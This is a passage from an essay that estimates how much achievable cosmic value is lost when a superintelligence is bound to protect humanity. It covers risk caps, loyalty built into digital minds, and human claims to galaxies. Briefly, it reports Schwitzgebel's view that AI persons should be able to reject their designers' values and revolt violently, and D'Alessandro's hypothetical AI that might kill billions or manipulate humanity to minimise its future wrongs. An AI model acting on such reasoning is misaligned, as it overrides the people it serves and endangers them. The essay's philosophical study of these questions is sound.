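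The reply may also justify more than a deontologist can accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes how the economist John Harsanyi started from the principle that an option better for each person in expectation should be chosen. He combined it with expected utility theory and impartiality to derive a form of utilitarianism for populations of fixed membership. A deontologist who relies on Harsanyi's starting principle may therefore have to give up the constraints. Actual consent would be a firmer basis, but people who don't exist yet can't give it.

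Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, uses the idea more sparingly. If behaviour raises nobody's risk of harm beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Otherwise, the constraint keeps its full force. In the model above, k drops to 1 for the unforeseeable effects of shopping, so both options score 0 and the choice depends only on the groceries. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, calls this the correct response to the paralysis argument. The ambulance case is harder for Unruh's version, since a machine that lowers everyone's overall chance of dying raises nobody's risk, unless being run over counts separately from dying of illness. Unruh's version still protects people better than the double-effect version does, because taking the Earth apart raises everyone's risk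 to the maximum.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another way out. They point out that the argument compares near-term benefits with long-term harms, so it loses its force against someone whose actions aim at the long-term future, for instance by making human extinction less likely. Southan's *Summary*, a short account of the paper, states the underlying condition that doing both harm and good can be at least as moral as doing nothing if the good is greater by enough. This way out demands a lot of people, who would have to devote their lives wholly to posterity, but hardly anything of a superintelligence, which has no leisure to give up.

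But this way out requires a finite k, and a finite k gives humanity no secure protection. If k is a million, a killing counts a million times as heavily as an equal benefit, so killing ten billion people counts as 10^16. That is far less than 10^45, Häggström's invented figure for the happier beings that could fill the Milky Way instead. A finite k that lets the machine settle other galaxies also lets it clear this one of humans, while an infinite k protects this one but stops the machine from settling the others.

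### Small risks that add up

Even if Unruh is right and the machine may ignore effects that don't raise anyone's risk, it must still deal with the risks it can foresee.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues for building absolute prohibitions into AI systems, partly to rule out the replacement of humanity. An AI with such a prohibition could agree that happier beings would make better use of people's resources and still not replace people with them. But a prohibition on killing doesn't settle how much risk of killing is acceptable. D'Alessandro points out that a ban on any act with a nonzero chance of serious harm leaves an AI unable to act, because nearly every act carries some chance of serious harm.

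The obvious repair is a probability threshold, but *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) shows a problem with it. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, perhaps on purpose, and you can stop it only by shooting the skier. Suppose the rule permits this if you are at least 95% sure that the skier is a murderer. If there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each independently 96% likely to be a murderer, the rule permits you to shoot either one. But the chance that both are murderers is only about 92%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

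Barrington's own proposal is to work out how many killings an act would cause on average, round that figure to the nearest multiple of some unit, and let ordinary benefits decide between acts that round to the same number. Driving to the shop rounds to zero, so it is allowed. Because he rounds the expected harm and not the probability, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing billions of people still counts, whereas a simple probability threshold would ignore it. In a footnote he considers someone who replaces one act that is certain to kill with many acts that each have a tiny chance of killing, so that each rounds to zero. His remedy is to make the rounding finer as an agent uses up its allowance, so that past risks count against future ones.

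For someone choosing whether to drive, that remedy is a technicality. For a machine with 10^22 star systems to settle, it decides nearly everything. Suppose that each settlement carries a one in 10^20 chance of going wrong in a way that kills protected people, perhaps because its machinery drifts from its purpose and turns on them. Suppose too that the rule caps the total risk, over all acts and all time, at one in a million. Both risk figures are invented, though 10^22 is in the middle of Ord's range for the stars within reach. When separate risks are small, they simply add, so the machine may settle

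10^-6 / 10^-20 = 10^14 systems.

That is about as many stars as 200 galaxies hold, but only one part in 100 million of what was available, so L is 99.999999%. In general, with a cap of R, a risk of r per system and N systems of equal value, L = 1 − R/(rN) whenever settling every system would exceed the cap.

A looser cap barely helps. Even if the rule allowed a total risk of one in two, the machine would have to stop at about 7 × 10^19 systems, and L would still exceed 99%. At the assumed risk per system, settling everything would lead to about 100 fatal accidents. The loss goes away only if the risk per system falls to one in 10^28.

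A rule that judged each act by itself, with the same cap of one in a million, would sacrifice none of the achievable good, because the risk from each settlement is 10^14 times smaller than the cap. But it would not protect people, because the machine's acts taken together would still be almost certain to kill them.

The sum assumes that the risks are independent, but settlements that run the same software may share the same flaw. If the only risk is a one in ten million chance that the software is dangerous, settling every system carries the same risk as settling one, and that risk fits under the cap. A shared risk above the cap would rule out settling even one system. If the machine could find out which hundred or so systems would go wrong, it could skip them and settle the rest.

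Distance also helps, if the rule protects only people in the Milky Way. Because space is expanding, a round trip at light speed is possible only to galaxies less than half as far away as the farthest that a one-way trip could reach. These make up an eighth of the reachable galaxies, and nothing that goes wrong in the other seven-eighths can ever affect the Milky Way. For probes travelling at half the speed of light, harm could return at light speed from about 30% of the galaxies they can reach, and for probes at a tenth of light speed, from about 75%. A machine with fast probes could therefore settle most of the galaxies within its reach and use its risk budget on the nearer ones, provided that the probes do no damage before they are out of range.

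### Harming nobody and keeping everybody safe

So far the rule has covered only the machine's own conduct. A machine can obey it by doing nothing, which makes the rule attractive but also causes the loss of achievable good. Doing nothing would not satisfy a duty to keep people safe, because the machine would also have to protect them from disease, asteroids and other people's weapons.

If that duty takes priority over everything else, it can use up the cosmos in another way. Suppose that spending n galaxies on defence leaves humanity with a risk of one in a billion divided by n (again, made-up numbers). The second galaxy halves the risk, and even the ten-billionth lowers it slightly. A machine that must make people as safe as possible before doing anything else would therefore never do anything else. If its duty were only to hold the risk below a fixed level, it could stop adding defences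 once the risk was that low.

Rules about one's own acts can turn into duties of this kind without anyone intending it. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that accepts a strong harm-benefit asymmetry and concludes that creating new people is wrong because their lives will contain harm. It expects humans to use it, or a later version of it, to create vast numbers of minds. If its rule is to minimize its violations over its whole existence, its best move may be to kill ten billion people now to avoid helping to create 10^23 or more later. Even if it is forbidden to commit a wrong now to prevent its own later ones, it might talk humanity out of having children. The safer rule forbids a wrong act at the moment of acting, without requiring the AI to minimize its future violations.

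Stopping also doesn't always count as doing nothing. MacAskill and Mogensen borrow a case from Jonathan Bennett in which an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. Lying still looks like killing. If a machine ran the hospitals and power stations, switching itself off might likewise count as killing, so a ban that relies on inaction as the safe option needs to specify how the machine may stop.

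Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Its hard constraints restrict only Claude's own actions, so Claude can always comply with them by refusing. They are meant mainly for cases where Claude knows or thinks it "quite likely" that an act would break one. Anthropic accepts the drawback that Claude should not undermine human oversight even to stop someone else's bioweapons attack.

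### Wordings that keep the loss small

With the invented figures above (10^22 systems, each with a one in 10^20 chance of causing a fatal accident), five ways of writing the ban give very different results.

| The machine may not … | Systems it may settle | Fractional loss | Result for protected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| take any risk of harm | none | about 100% | no danger from settlement |
| exceed a one-in-a-million risk in total, ever | 10^14 | 99.999999% | almost no danger |
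| exceed a one-in-a-million risk in any single act | all | close to 0 | a fatal accident is nearly certain in the end |
| exceed a one-in-a-million risk over any person's lifetime | all, if it takes ten billion years | close to 0 | one fatal accident per 100 million years |
| harm anyone intentionally | all, and the Earth as well | 0 | no protection |

The cap on each person's lifetime risk looks the most promising. A hundred accidents spread evenly over ten billion years come to one every 100 million years, so someone who lives for a century faces a risk of one in a million. Settling the universe at that pace may sacrifice little of the achievable good, since crossing to the farther galaxies takes billions of years anyway. The cap also fits Unruh's view, especially if it compares each person's risk with the risk they would have faced without the machine. About 100 people die on American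 roads every day, or close to one American in a hundred over a lifetime. If the machine only ended those deaths, it would lower each American's risk by thousands of times as much as settling the universe raised it.

Each individual would then be very safe, but humanity as a whole would not be. If the accidents killed everyone, the first would probably happen within a few hundred million years, before the Earth becomes uninhabitable in roughly a billion. Whether that breaks the promise to protect humanity depends on whether the promise was made to the people alive at any given time or to the species.

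Anyone who wants humanity to last needs a cap on the total risk, and that cap sacrifices little of the achievable good only if the machine may spend resources on making itself safe. A defence around the Milky Way that stopped all but one in 100 million of the accidents would reduce the risk per system to one in 10^28, and every system could then be settled within the original cap. The ban on knowingly killing people, or on acts likely to kill them, can also stay absolute with almost no loss, because settling an empty galaxy seldom requires either.

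## Protection that limits every other mind

The Milky Way preserve would protect humanity with little loss of achievable good only if everyone outside it left it alone for billions of years. The minds outside would control nearly all the matter and energy within reach, and the humans inside could do little if those minds turned against them. A superintelligence could prevent that by shaping what the outside minds want or restricting what they can do. Either measure would apply across the other 20 billion galaxies, so it could sacrifice far more achievable good than setting aside one galaxy.

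### How the bargain could come undone

After proposing the 99.99% split, Shulman and Bostrom say that the harder problem is stopping one side from trampling the other later on, which could happen without an invasion. If a state pays every citizen, human or digital, the same basic income, the payment will shrink below what a human needs to survive as digital minds multiply. If the state instead spends money where it does the most good, it will buy a digital mind a year of life before it buys a human a day. And if every mind has a vote, digital minds will soon control taxes and property law. Humans could claim a special privilege, but Shulman and Bostrom ask whether that would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

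Shulman and Bostrom think some limits on digital minds would be fair, judging by whether people would accept the same limits on themselves. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine, societies would probably ration births. If people could copy themselves, constitutions would stop them from winning elections that way, perhaps by giving each person and their copies a single shared vote. Such rules still need someone who wants to keep them, so Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same.

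Shulman and Bostrom see little wrong with the outcome of designing digital minds to respect humans, because many people already accept protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The method troubles them more. Parents teach children to respect institutions, but editing a child's genes to guarantee that respect would bypass the child's own mind. In response, they argue that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to preserve. They add that a "light touch" preference for respecting humans might cause no inner conflict and leave the mind free to live its life. They don't claim that these replies settle the matter.

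### A flaw in every galaxy

If engineered consent makes a mind's life worse, the loss depends on how much worse and on the way different goods combine. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future of happy and free clones could then fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity, and a future of varied, happy "engineered drones" could fall short because it lacks autonomy.

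In one example, the six scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021, almost entirely because of the 0.03. Raising that score to 0.9 would raise the product to about 0.64.

In another example, the value of the future is the product of five factors, each equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, whereas one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48.

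Now suppose that protecting humanity means building a loyalty into every mind outside the Milky Way, and that this loyalty halves one factor, autonomy, and changes nothing else. (The half is made up.) Each outside galaxy then yields v/2 instead of v. With N galaxies and a human galaxy worth h, the fractional loss is

L = 1 − [(N − 1)(v/2) + h] / (Nv) = 1/2 + (1/2 − h/v)/N.

With 20 billion galaxies and h between 0 and v, the last term is at most one part in 40 billion. Halving one factor would therefore lose half of the achievable value, whether humans keep a galaxy, a solar system or one house. Halving two factors would lose three-quarters, and cutting all five by a tenth would lose 41%. Cutting one factor by one part in 20 billion would lose as much as giving up the whole Milky Way.

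The loss is larger if the factors multiply, but the argument doesn't depend on multiplication. If value were instead the average of five factors that all start at 1, halving one of them would lose a tenth of the total, which is still two billion times as much as one galaxy.

One critic objects that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing, such as a cosmos full of suffering. Allowing negative scores would not fix this, because two negative factors multiply to a positive one. The number of factors is also arbitrary, and the expected value falls from about 0.001 with ten factors to about 10^-30 with a hundred. The factors may not be independent either, since a lasting peace between humans and digital minds might make both happier. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how good the future will be, but they do show how a flaw that reaches every galaxy differs from one confined to a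 border.

Moral theories also disagree about which factors to include. Hedonistic consequentialism has no separate factor for autonomy, so making minds loyal loses no value if they are just as happy. On a theory that values autonomy, knowledge or friendship for their own sake, making minds loyal might lose a lot of value, but so would filling the cosmos with hedonium. The best cosmos without protection for humanity would, on such a theory, be full of free and varied minds.

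### What a loyal mind might lack

Philosophers have mostly discussed the more extreme case of servants. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagines AIs that matter morally, are about as sophisticated as humans, and want nothing except to serve. They enjoy the work, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy.

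Part of Bales's reason is that such a servant's wishes all derive from somebody else's, as when it wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room. He compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike the servant, even she has some wishes of her own. The other part is how the servant came to have its wishes. In a story by Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises Beth, a relaxed student who is thriving in her own way, to make her as industrious as her classmate Ann. The two now think alike, yet only Ann seems autonomous, so autonomy must depend on a person's history as well as their present state of mind.

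In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects both to servitude and to designing AI persons that don't recognise their own worth. His main example is Klara, the devoted artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who would gladly die to make a child's life modestly better. Schwitzgebel thinks recognising one's own worth is good in itself. He asks readers to imagine a being that doesn't recognise its worth, then to change that and as little else as possible, and expects them to agree that the universe has improved. He also finds it odd to hold that everyone should respect all persons except themselves.

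A self-respecting soldier might throw himself on a grenade to save a child's life, but he would be mistaken to do it to save the child's left hand. A fully safe and aligned AI, in Schwitzgebel's sense, would have to sacrifice itself in both cases. Schwitzgebel concludes that AI persons should be able to reject their designers' values, and even to revolt violently if people treat them badly enough.

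An act can be wrong without making the outcome worse, and L measures only outcomes. But Bales calls autonomy a central good in a life, and Schwitzgebel says explicitly that a universe with more self-respect is better. Both claims give reasons to expect a larger L.

Pruss (2026) goes further, arguing that people have no right to impose a purpose on a person they make, even the purpose of living freely. If he is right, designing a person is always wrong, whether or not the design includes loyalty to humans. This objection can't make the protected cosmos worse than an unprotected one full of designed minds, but it could matter if the best cosmos contained only minds that nobody had designed.

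Respecting a border constrains a mind much less than servitude does. Bales allows that an AI could serve humans "to some extent" without losing its autonomy, if it also had many other wishes and could revise or give up a good number of them. Humans arguably start life with some desires they can't shed, such as those for food and warmth, and can still run their own lives. A built-in wish to leave the Milky Way alone might likewise be compatible with autonomy.

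Schwitzgebel's argument is harder to satisfy because it concerns cases where humans behave badly. If people in the preserve began torturing digital minds, self-respecting neighbours would want to stop them. Schwitzgebel condemns the kind of loyalty that would rule this out, but loyalty with an exception for serious abuse would give humans a weaker guarantee. He accepts an exception to his own policy if making one safe and aligned superintelligence were the only way to save humanity, but filling billions of galaxies with such minds would be a much larger exception.

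### Minds that endorse the arrangement

On the opposite view, minds that sincerely want to protect humans lose nothing by doing so. Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian would probably welcome a world of delighted AI servants. The case may be even stronger on theories that measure well-being by how far people get what they want. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers could give digital minds wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. A wish for the Milky Way to be left alone would likewise be satisfied without anyone doing anything.

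Steve Petersen, the best-known defender of designing AI servants, argues that if a person can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, engineers can reasonably design an AI that will make the same choice. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that AIs should be free to explore values other than those their makers might impose. They give the dishwasher's choice more weight because he grew up able to try out other values and reject the ones he was taught.

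Petersen's side can also argue that a loyal mind has no complaint, since without the loyalty it would not have existed. Bales answers with Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child to sell it into slavery, which is wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. L, though, doesn't depend on whether anyone has a complaint. The resources that run a loyal mind could have run a freer one, and if the freer life is better, some value is lost.

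The main question is how much value a mind loses by having a built-in wish to spare a galaxy, and nobody has a way to measure it. Every digital mind comes from a designer or a training process, so the relevant comparison is between two designed minds, only one of which has this wish. The loss might be close to zero, but it would have to be less than one part in 20 billion for the sliver argument to hold with its original numbers.

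### How many minds need to be loyal

Only some of the minds outside need to uphold the arrangement. If loyal minds account for a share g of the achievable value outside, and loyalty removes a fraction d of the value of their lives, L is approximately g × d. For example, if g is two thirds, as with a two-thirds supermajority, and d is one half, about a third of all achievable value is lost.

Distance can reduce that share, since nothing in the farther seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies can ever affect the Milky Way. Designers could build the minds there without the loyalty, or let it lapse once the travellers had passed the point of no return. If every mind in the nearer eighth were loyal, L would be 1/8 × 1/2, or about 6%. If ships travelled at half the speed of light, about 30% of the galaxies could threaten home and L would be 15%. At a tenth of the speed of light, about 75% could,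 and L would be more than a third.

These figures still assume that loyalty halves the value of a life. With a light-touch wish that removes only a millionth of that value, and ships that travel at light speed, L would be about one in eight million. That is small by most standards, but it equals the loss of 2,500 galaxies.

### Keeping a promise for billions of years

Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls this one of the weakest points in his case. He describes his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it, though he links to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

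There is a simple reason to take the idea seriously anyway. Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors understand things differently, whereas software can keep exact copies of its goals and check them against one another. Suppose the guardians keep five copies, compare them every year, and restore any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has a one in a million chance of corruption in a year, three or more will fail together with a probability of about

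10 × (10^-6)^3 = 10^-17 per year.

Over ten billion years, the chance of losing the original goals is then about one in ten million. This calculation uses an invented failure rate and covers only accidents that strike each copy independently. An enemy could attack all five copies at once, and any mistake in the original goals would be preserved along with the rest. The guardians would also have to interpret the goals. After a billion years in which people have redesigned their bodies and merged with machines, the guardians might reasonably disagree about who counts as human.

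Free minds can also decide to stop protecting humanity. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that each generation of a thousand years has a one in a million chance of deciding, after reflection, to end the arrangement. Ten billion years contain ten million generations, so the arrangement would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving. For a 99% chance, the risk per generation would have to be about one in a billion. Minds that predictable are hardly free to reconsider, unless the reasons to spare humans are so good that free minds would keep reaching the same conclusion on their own. If the reasons are that good, engineers could leave the loyalty out. Otherwise, making the guarantee last longer makes the guardians less free, which raises d.

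### Settlements that endanger everyone

Settlers who wish humans well could still kill them by accident. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists disasters that might destroy an entire galactic civilisation. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a region of space falls into a more stable state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying all matter in its path. The essay gives a 50% chance that this is physically possible. Another is a self-replicating spacecraft that hunts down life. One such disaster would be enough, and every independent settlement adds to the chance that it happens.

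Ord has made the same point about scale. In a galaxy with a hundred billion settled star systems, each century would carry as much of this kind of risk as a single system would face in a hundred billion centuries. If each system had a one in 10^15 chance per century of starting such a disaster (another invented figure), the galaxy could expect one every million years.

The replies to the essay are fairly persuasive against the word "probably". One commenter argued that probes flying apart at close to the speed of light would escape one another's disasters, so most future value might be lost but not all of it. Another held that once a civilisation has surrounded even one star with energy collectors, hardly anything could wipe it out unless current physics is deeply wrong. On that view, galaxy-wide disasters are an unlikely extreme, but even an unlikely extreme matters for a guarantee meant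 to last ten billion years. If the laws of physics allow vacuum decay, every settlement with enough energy could cause it, so spreading out would multiply the danger.

The essay's author wants a government in place before settlement begins. It would have to know every route to catastrophe, watch for activity along any of them, and have the power to intervene. The author remarks that these conditions "basically describe God". A gentler version would limit how many stars anyone may own, or would put the same AI in charge of every star system so that none diverges. All of these proposals reduce freedom or variety across the settled galaxies, where the product model predicts the largest losses.

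Limiting settlement itself could be simpler. A complete ban would lose nearly all the achievable good, but settlers could skip the nearest eighth of the reachable galaxies and settle only the rest. If ships travelled at close to the speed of light, L would be about 12.5%, and the distant minds could be as free and varied as they liked. This would not protect humans from disasters that began inside the Milky Way, where humans might have billions of settlements.

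## Human claims that grow with the frontier

The calculations so far limit humanity to one galaxy or another territory fixed in advance. But protecting people usually means protecting what they are entitled to, and their entitlements may grow. Their descendants may need more room, the law may give them ownership of the stars, or the superintelligence may let them decide how every galaxy is used. Any of these could expand humanity's claim from one galaxy to the whole affectable universe.

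### Thirty-four doublings

Suppose a superintelligence guarantees everyone a fixed amount to live on, and the population grows by 1% a year. The total owed then doubles every 70 years. A population that needs the resources of one star would need the 10^11 stars of a galaxy after about 2,500 years, and 10^22 stars, a middling estimate of the number within reach, after about 5,100. Going from one galaxy to the 20 billion within reach takes only 34 doublings.

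Karnofsky makes a similar comparison in *This Can't Go On*. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size, and the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms. One reader found the link between economic output and atoms obscure. The reader has a point, because people can make better things out of the same matter. But a population can't keep growing forever this way, because every body or computer needs its own matter and energy.

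Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when such growth has to stop. At 1% a year, energy demand reaches the Sun's entire output in about 3,000 years. People then need other stars, from a sphere of space whose volume must also grow by 1% a year. Its radius grows by a third of that rate, so the larger the sphere, the faster its edge has to move. The edge reaches the speed of light, c, when

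radius = 3c / r = 3 / 0.01 = 300 light-years,

where r is the growth rate. This happens about 4,400 years from now, when people are using some 440,000 times the Sun's output. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so growth of 1% a year has to end with nearly all of the home galaxy still unsettled. At 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, it ends after about 240 years, only 20 light-years out.

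*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes an earlier version of this argument, which McInnes called the light cage. He thought that a civilisation at the limit would either collapse or agree to stop growing. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a third possibility, a civilisation that grows exponentially at its frontier and keeps the population behind it within what local resources can support. It could fill the galaxy in a few million years. McInnes conceded this, though he doubted that such a civilisation would expand indefinitely.

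So light speed rules out steady percentage growth, but it doesn't stop people from claiming each star as they reach it. Their claims don't have to grow quickly, either. A claim to one galaxy that grew by one part in a billion each year would cover all 20 billion galaxies within reach in about 24 billion years. Ord calculates that even ships travelling at the speed of light would need 30 billion years to reach half of them.

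Ord also points out that computers can do more with the same energy as the universe cools. In 500 billion years they could do about a trillion times as much as now, if anyone can build hardware that works at such low temperatures, which may be impossible. If most of the achievable value lies that far ahead, a human claim that takes 24 billion years to cover everything still covers nearly all of that value. A superintelligence could settle the other galaxies before the claim reached them, but it would then have to evict whoever lived there.

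### Stopping at one-eighth

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose a limit of this kind. They argue that humanity should use at most one-eighth of the planets, moons, asteroids and comets it could exploit, for as long as its economy grows exponentially. They chose one-eighth because three more doublings would use up everything, and people seldom notice the problem before those last three doublings.

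If the space economy grew by 3.5% a year, as the use of iron has since the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would double every 20 years and be using one-eighth of the available material after about 400. People would then have 60 years to move to an economy that needs no new materials before the rest ran out. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the main asteroid belt, but that would allow only about three more doublings, or another 60 years.

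Elvis and Milligan don't consider the limit harsh, since one-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known iron ore reserves. They want governments to adopt it centuries early, before anybody has a large stake in breaking it.

The same rule would be far too generous for the cosmos. One-eighth of the affectable universe is 2.5 billion galaxies, and keeping them for humans could lose up to 12.5% of the achievable value. Elvis and Milligan want to prevent a crash, so a late warning is enough for them. Anyone who wants to keep the fractional loss tiny has to cap human claims more than 30 doublings before they reach one-eighth, when nearly everything still looks empty.

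### Two galaxies each

A legal system could give humans everything at once, instead of letting their claims grow. Dividing 10^21 stars, the low end of Ord's range, among ten billion people gives each person 100 billion stars. Counted in galaxies, each person's share is two. Nothing would be left unclaimed for the greater good, so any achievable value beyond the Milky Way would depend on what the owners do.

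Some writers take property in space seriously. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a LessWrong reply, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, its epilogue gives people claims to space resources that they may sell, so those who were rich before the transition end up with other people's galaxies. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that this distribution might then become permanent, because once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate and nobody overtakes anybody else.

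*On owning galaxies* calls the idea that people will trade AI shares for galaxies "a huge lack of imagination", and argues that property rights are unlikely to survive the upheaval superintelligence would bring. That forecast may well be right, but a superintelligence built to protect humans might be instructed to respect their property, and it could then enforce claims that would otherwise be worthless.

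MacAskill and Moorhouse find a drawback in each obvious way of allocating the stars. If the first to arrive may keep what they find, a few people could end up with nearly everything. If everyone gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many stars go to people who have no use for them or waste them.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* proposes to ban the sale of shares, much as many countries ban the sale of organs. It compares tradable shares to the vouchers for state companies that Russians received after the Soviet Union fell. They sold most of these vouchers cheaply to people who became very powerful. A ban would protect owners from bad deals, but it would also stop an owner who doesn't care about distant galaxies from selling them to someone with a better use for them. The post predicts that nearly everyone will find some use for a share, if only to "mine it and send the output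 home to Earth", but nothing sent from seven-eighths of the reachable galaxies could ever arrive.

### Whether wants run out

The usual reply is that nobody needs 100 billion stars. People's wants for themselves level off as they get richer, but their wish to do good levels off more slowly or not at all, so we should expect very rich people to give nearly everything away. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this argument has some force.

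A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose an owner keeps s stars, gives g stars to a good cause, and gets satisfaction ln(s) + ag, where a measures how much the owner cares about the cause. The logarithm means that each doubling of the stars kept adds the same satisfaction. The owner does best by keeping stars until one more would add no more satisfaction than giving it away, which happens when 1/s = a, or s = 1/a. If a is one in a million (an invented figure), an owner with 100 billion stars keeps a million and gives away the other 99.999%. An owner with the same values but only 100,000 stars gives away none.

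The model also applies to causes that aren't good. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that great wealth goes towards whichever want levels off most slowly, and that this want may be selfish. Someone might collect galaxies for their own sake or want ever more shrines to themselves. Two rivals might each insist on having more galaxy-sized works of art than the other, and neither would ever have enough. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* adds a more sympathetic example. People may tire of bigger mansions but not of being alive, and a thousand galaxies have enough usable energy to keep a mind going about a thousand times as long as one galaxy could.

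Someone who wants more life probably wastes less value than someone who wants shrines, because a shrine that nobody visits produces no happiness. If the owner of a galaxy is happy, the galaxy produces a great deal of happiness, and on a hedonistic view the only loss is the difference between the owner's pleasure and the most pleasure the same energy could produce.

There isn't much evidence about how people would behave with so much wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. They treat this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more generous. It is weak partly because a billionaire can still buy companies and political influence that a millionaire can't, so even a billion dollars may be too little to test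 whether people run out of things to want.

### Who would buy the spare galaxies

If some people's wants do run out, they can trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse define moral trade as a bargain people make because they think it improves the world. In their main example, most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of utopia and a small group wants the greatest total well-being. The majority takes the Milky Way, the small group takes every other accessible galaxy, and both get nearly everything they wanted. This is the sliver argument again, except that it depends on an agreement between owners.

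Trade helps much less when two groups both want as many galaxies as possible. If each starts with half of them and values only its own projects, each gets half of its ideal future, and trading can't improve on that. They would do better with a project that both value. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who care about pleasure and people who care about wisdom might create minds that are both blissful and wise. If each group valued a future full of such minds at 80% of its ideal (an invented figure), both would move from 50% to 80%. But two groups that want to build temples to different gods have no such option, even though their aims look similar.

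How much value is lost therefore depends on who holds which wants and on what the contented owners do with their spare galaxies. Imagine a population in which everyone owns an equal share:

- 90% are content with very little.
- 8% want as many monuments as possible, which have no moral value.
- 2% want to put as many galaxies as possible to the best use.

These proportions are made up, but they match MacAskill and Moorhouse's rough guess that altruists may be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population. In this example, altruists are 2% of everyone and 20% of people with unlimited wants.

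| What the contented 90% do with their spare galaxies | Galaxies put to the best use | Fractional loss |
|---|---|---|
| leave them idle, or may not sell them | 2% | 98% |
| sell them to whoever pays most | 20% | 80% |
| give them to the altruists | 92% | 8% |

In the middle row, everyone with unlimited wants can offer equally much in trade, perhaps pleasant planets near Earth in exchange for remote galaxies. The monument builders outnumber the altruists by four to one, so they get four-fifths of what is on offer. If only one in ten altruists were right about the best use and the others' projects were worth nothing, the loss in that row would rise to 98%.

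So it is not enough for most people to have modest wants. If they sell their galaxies to the highest bidder, people with unlimited wants will decide how to use them, and few of those buyers may care about the greater good. Giving the galaxies away works much better than selling them, but the owners have to care a little about where they go.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people who bargained now might be satisfied with goods they will soon have enough of. Once they are rich enough to have all of those, their remaining wants may have no limit, and they will be much harder to buy out. Deals also need enforcing. Someone paid to fill a distant galaxy with happy minds could build monuments there instead, and nobody might find out in time to stop it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes that every spacecraft leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent guardian to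 enforce property rights on arrival, because distant owners can't punish violations afterwards. Bargaining can also lead to threats, which can destroy more value than trade creates.

### Choosing for every galaxy

People could prevent most of the achievable good without owning or using anything outside the Milky Way. If morality contains little more than a harm constraint, a superintelligence with the moral permissibility target will follow humanity's extrapolated wishes about distant galaxies, and will keep them empty if that is what people would want.

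People might have decent reasons to want most of the accessible universe left unused. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that, from some environmentalist points of view, the best outcome might be to keep most of it as a nature reserve. Other people might just be content at home. But on a linear view, if the future held only the hundred billion wonderfully happy people of what MacAskill and Moorhouse call common-sense utopia, almost 100% of the achievable value would be lost.

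Defenders of extrapolated volition can reply that people who knew more and thought longer might want the best use for every galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that longer thought would lead people to agree. Two people who start in the same place are still close together after each walks ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who both concluded that only pleasure matters could still disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently.

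Part of the worry in *Convergence and Compromise* is that people would refuse to act on what they would believe after ideal reflection. A machine that follows extrapolated volition largely avoids this problem because it acts on those conclusions itself, but people's extrapolated wishes could still conflict. Yudkowsky's version acts only where wishes cohere, so if they conflicted widely, the machine would most likely leave the distant galaxies alone. A majority vote could have a similar effect because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, a majority could ban uses that it doesn't value but a minority values enormously.

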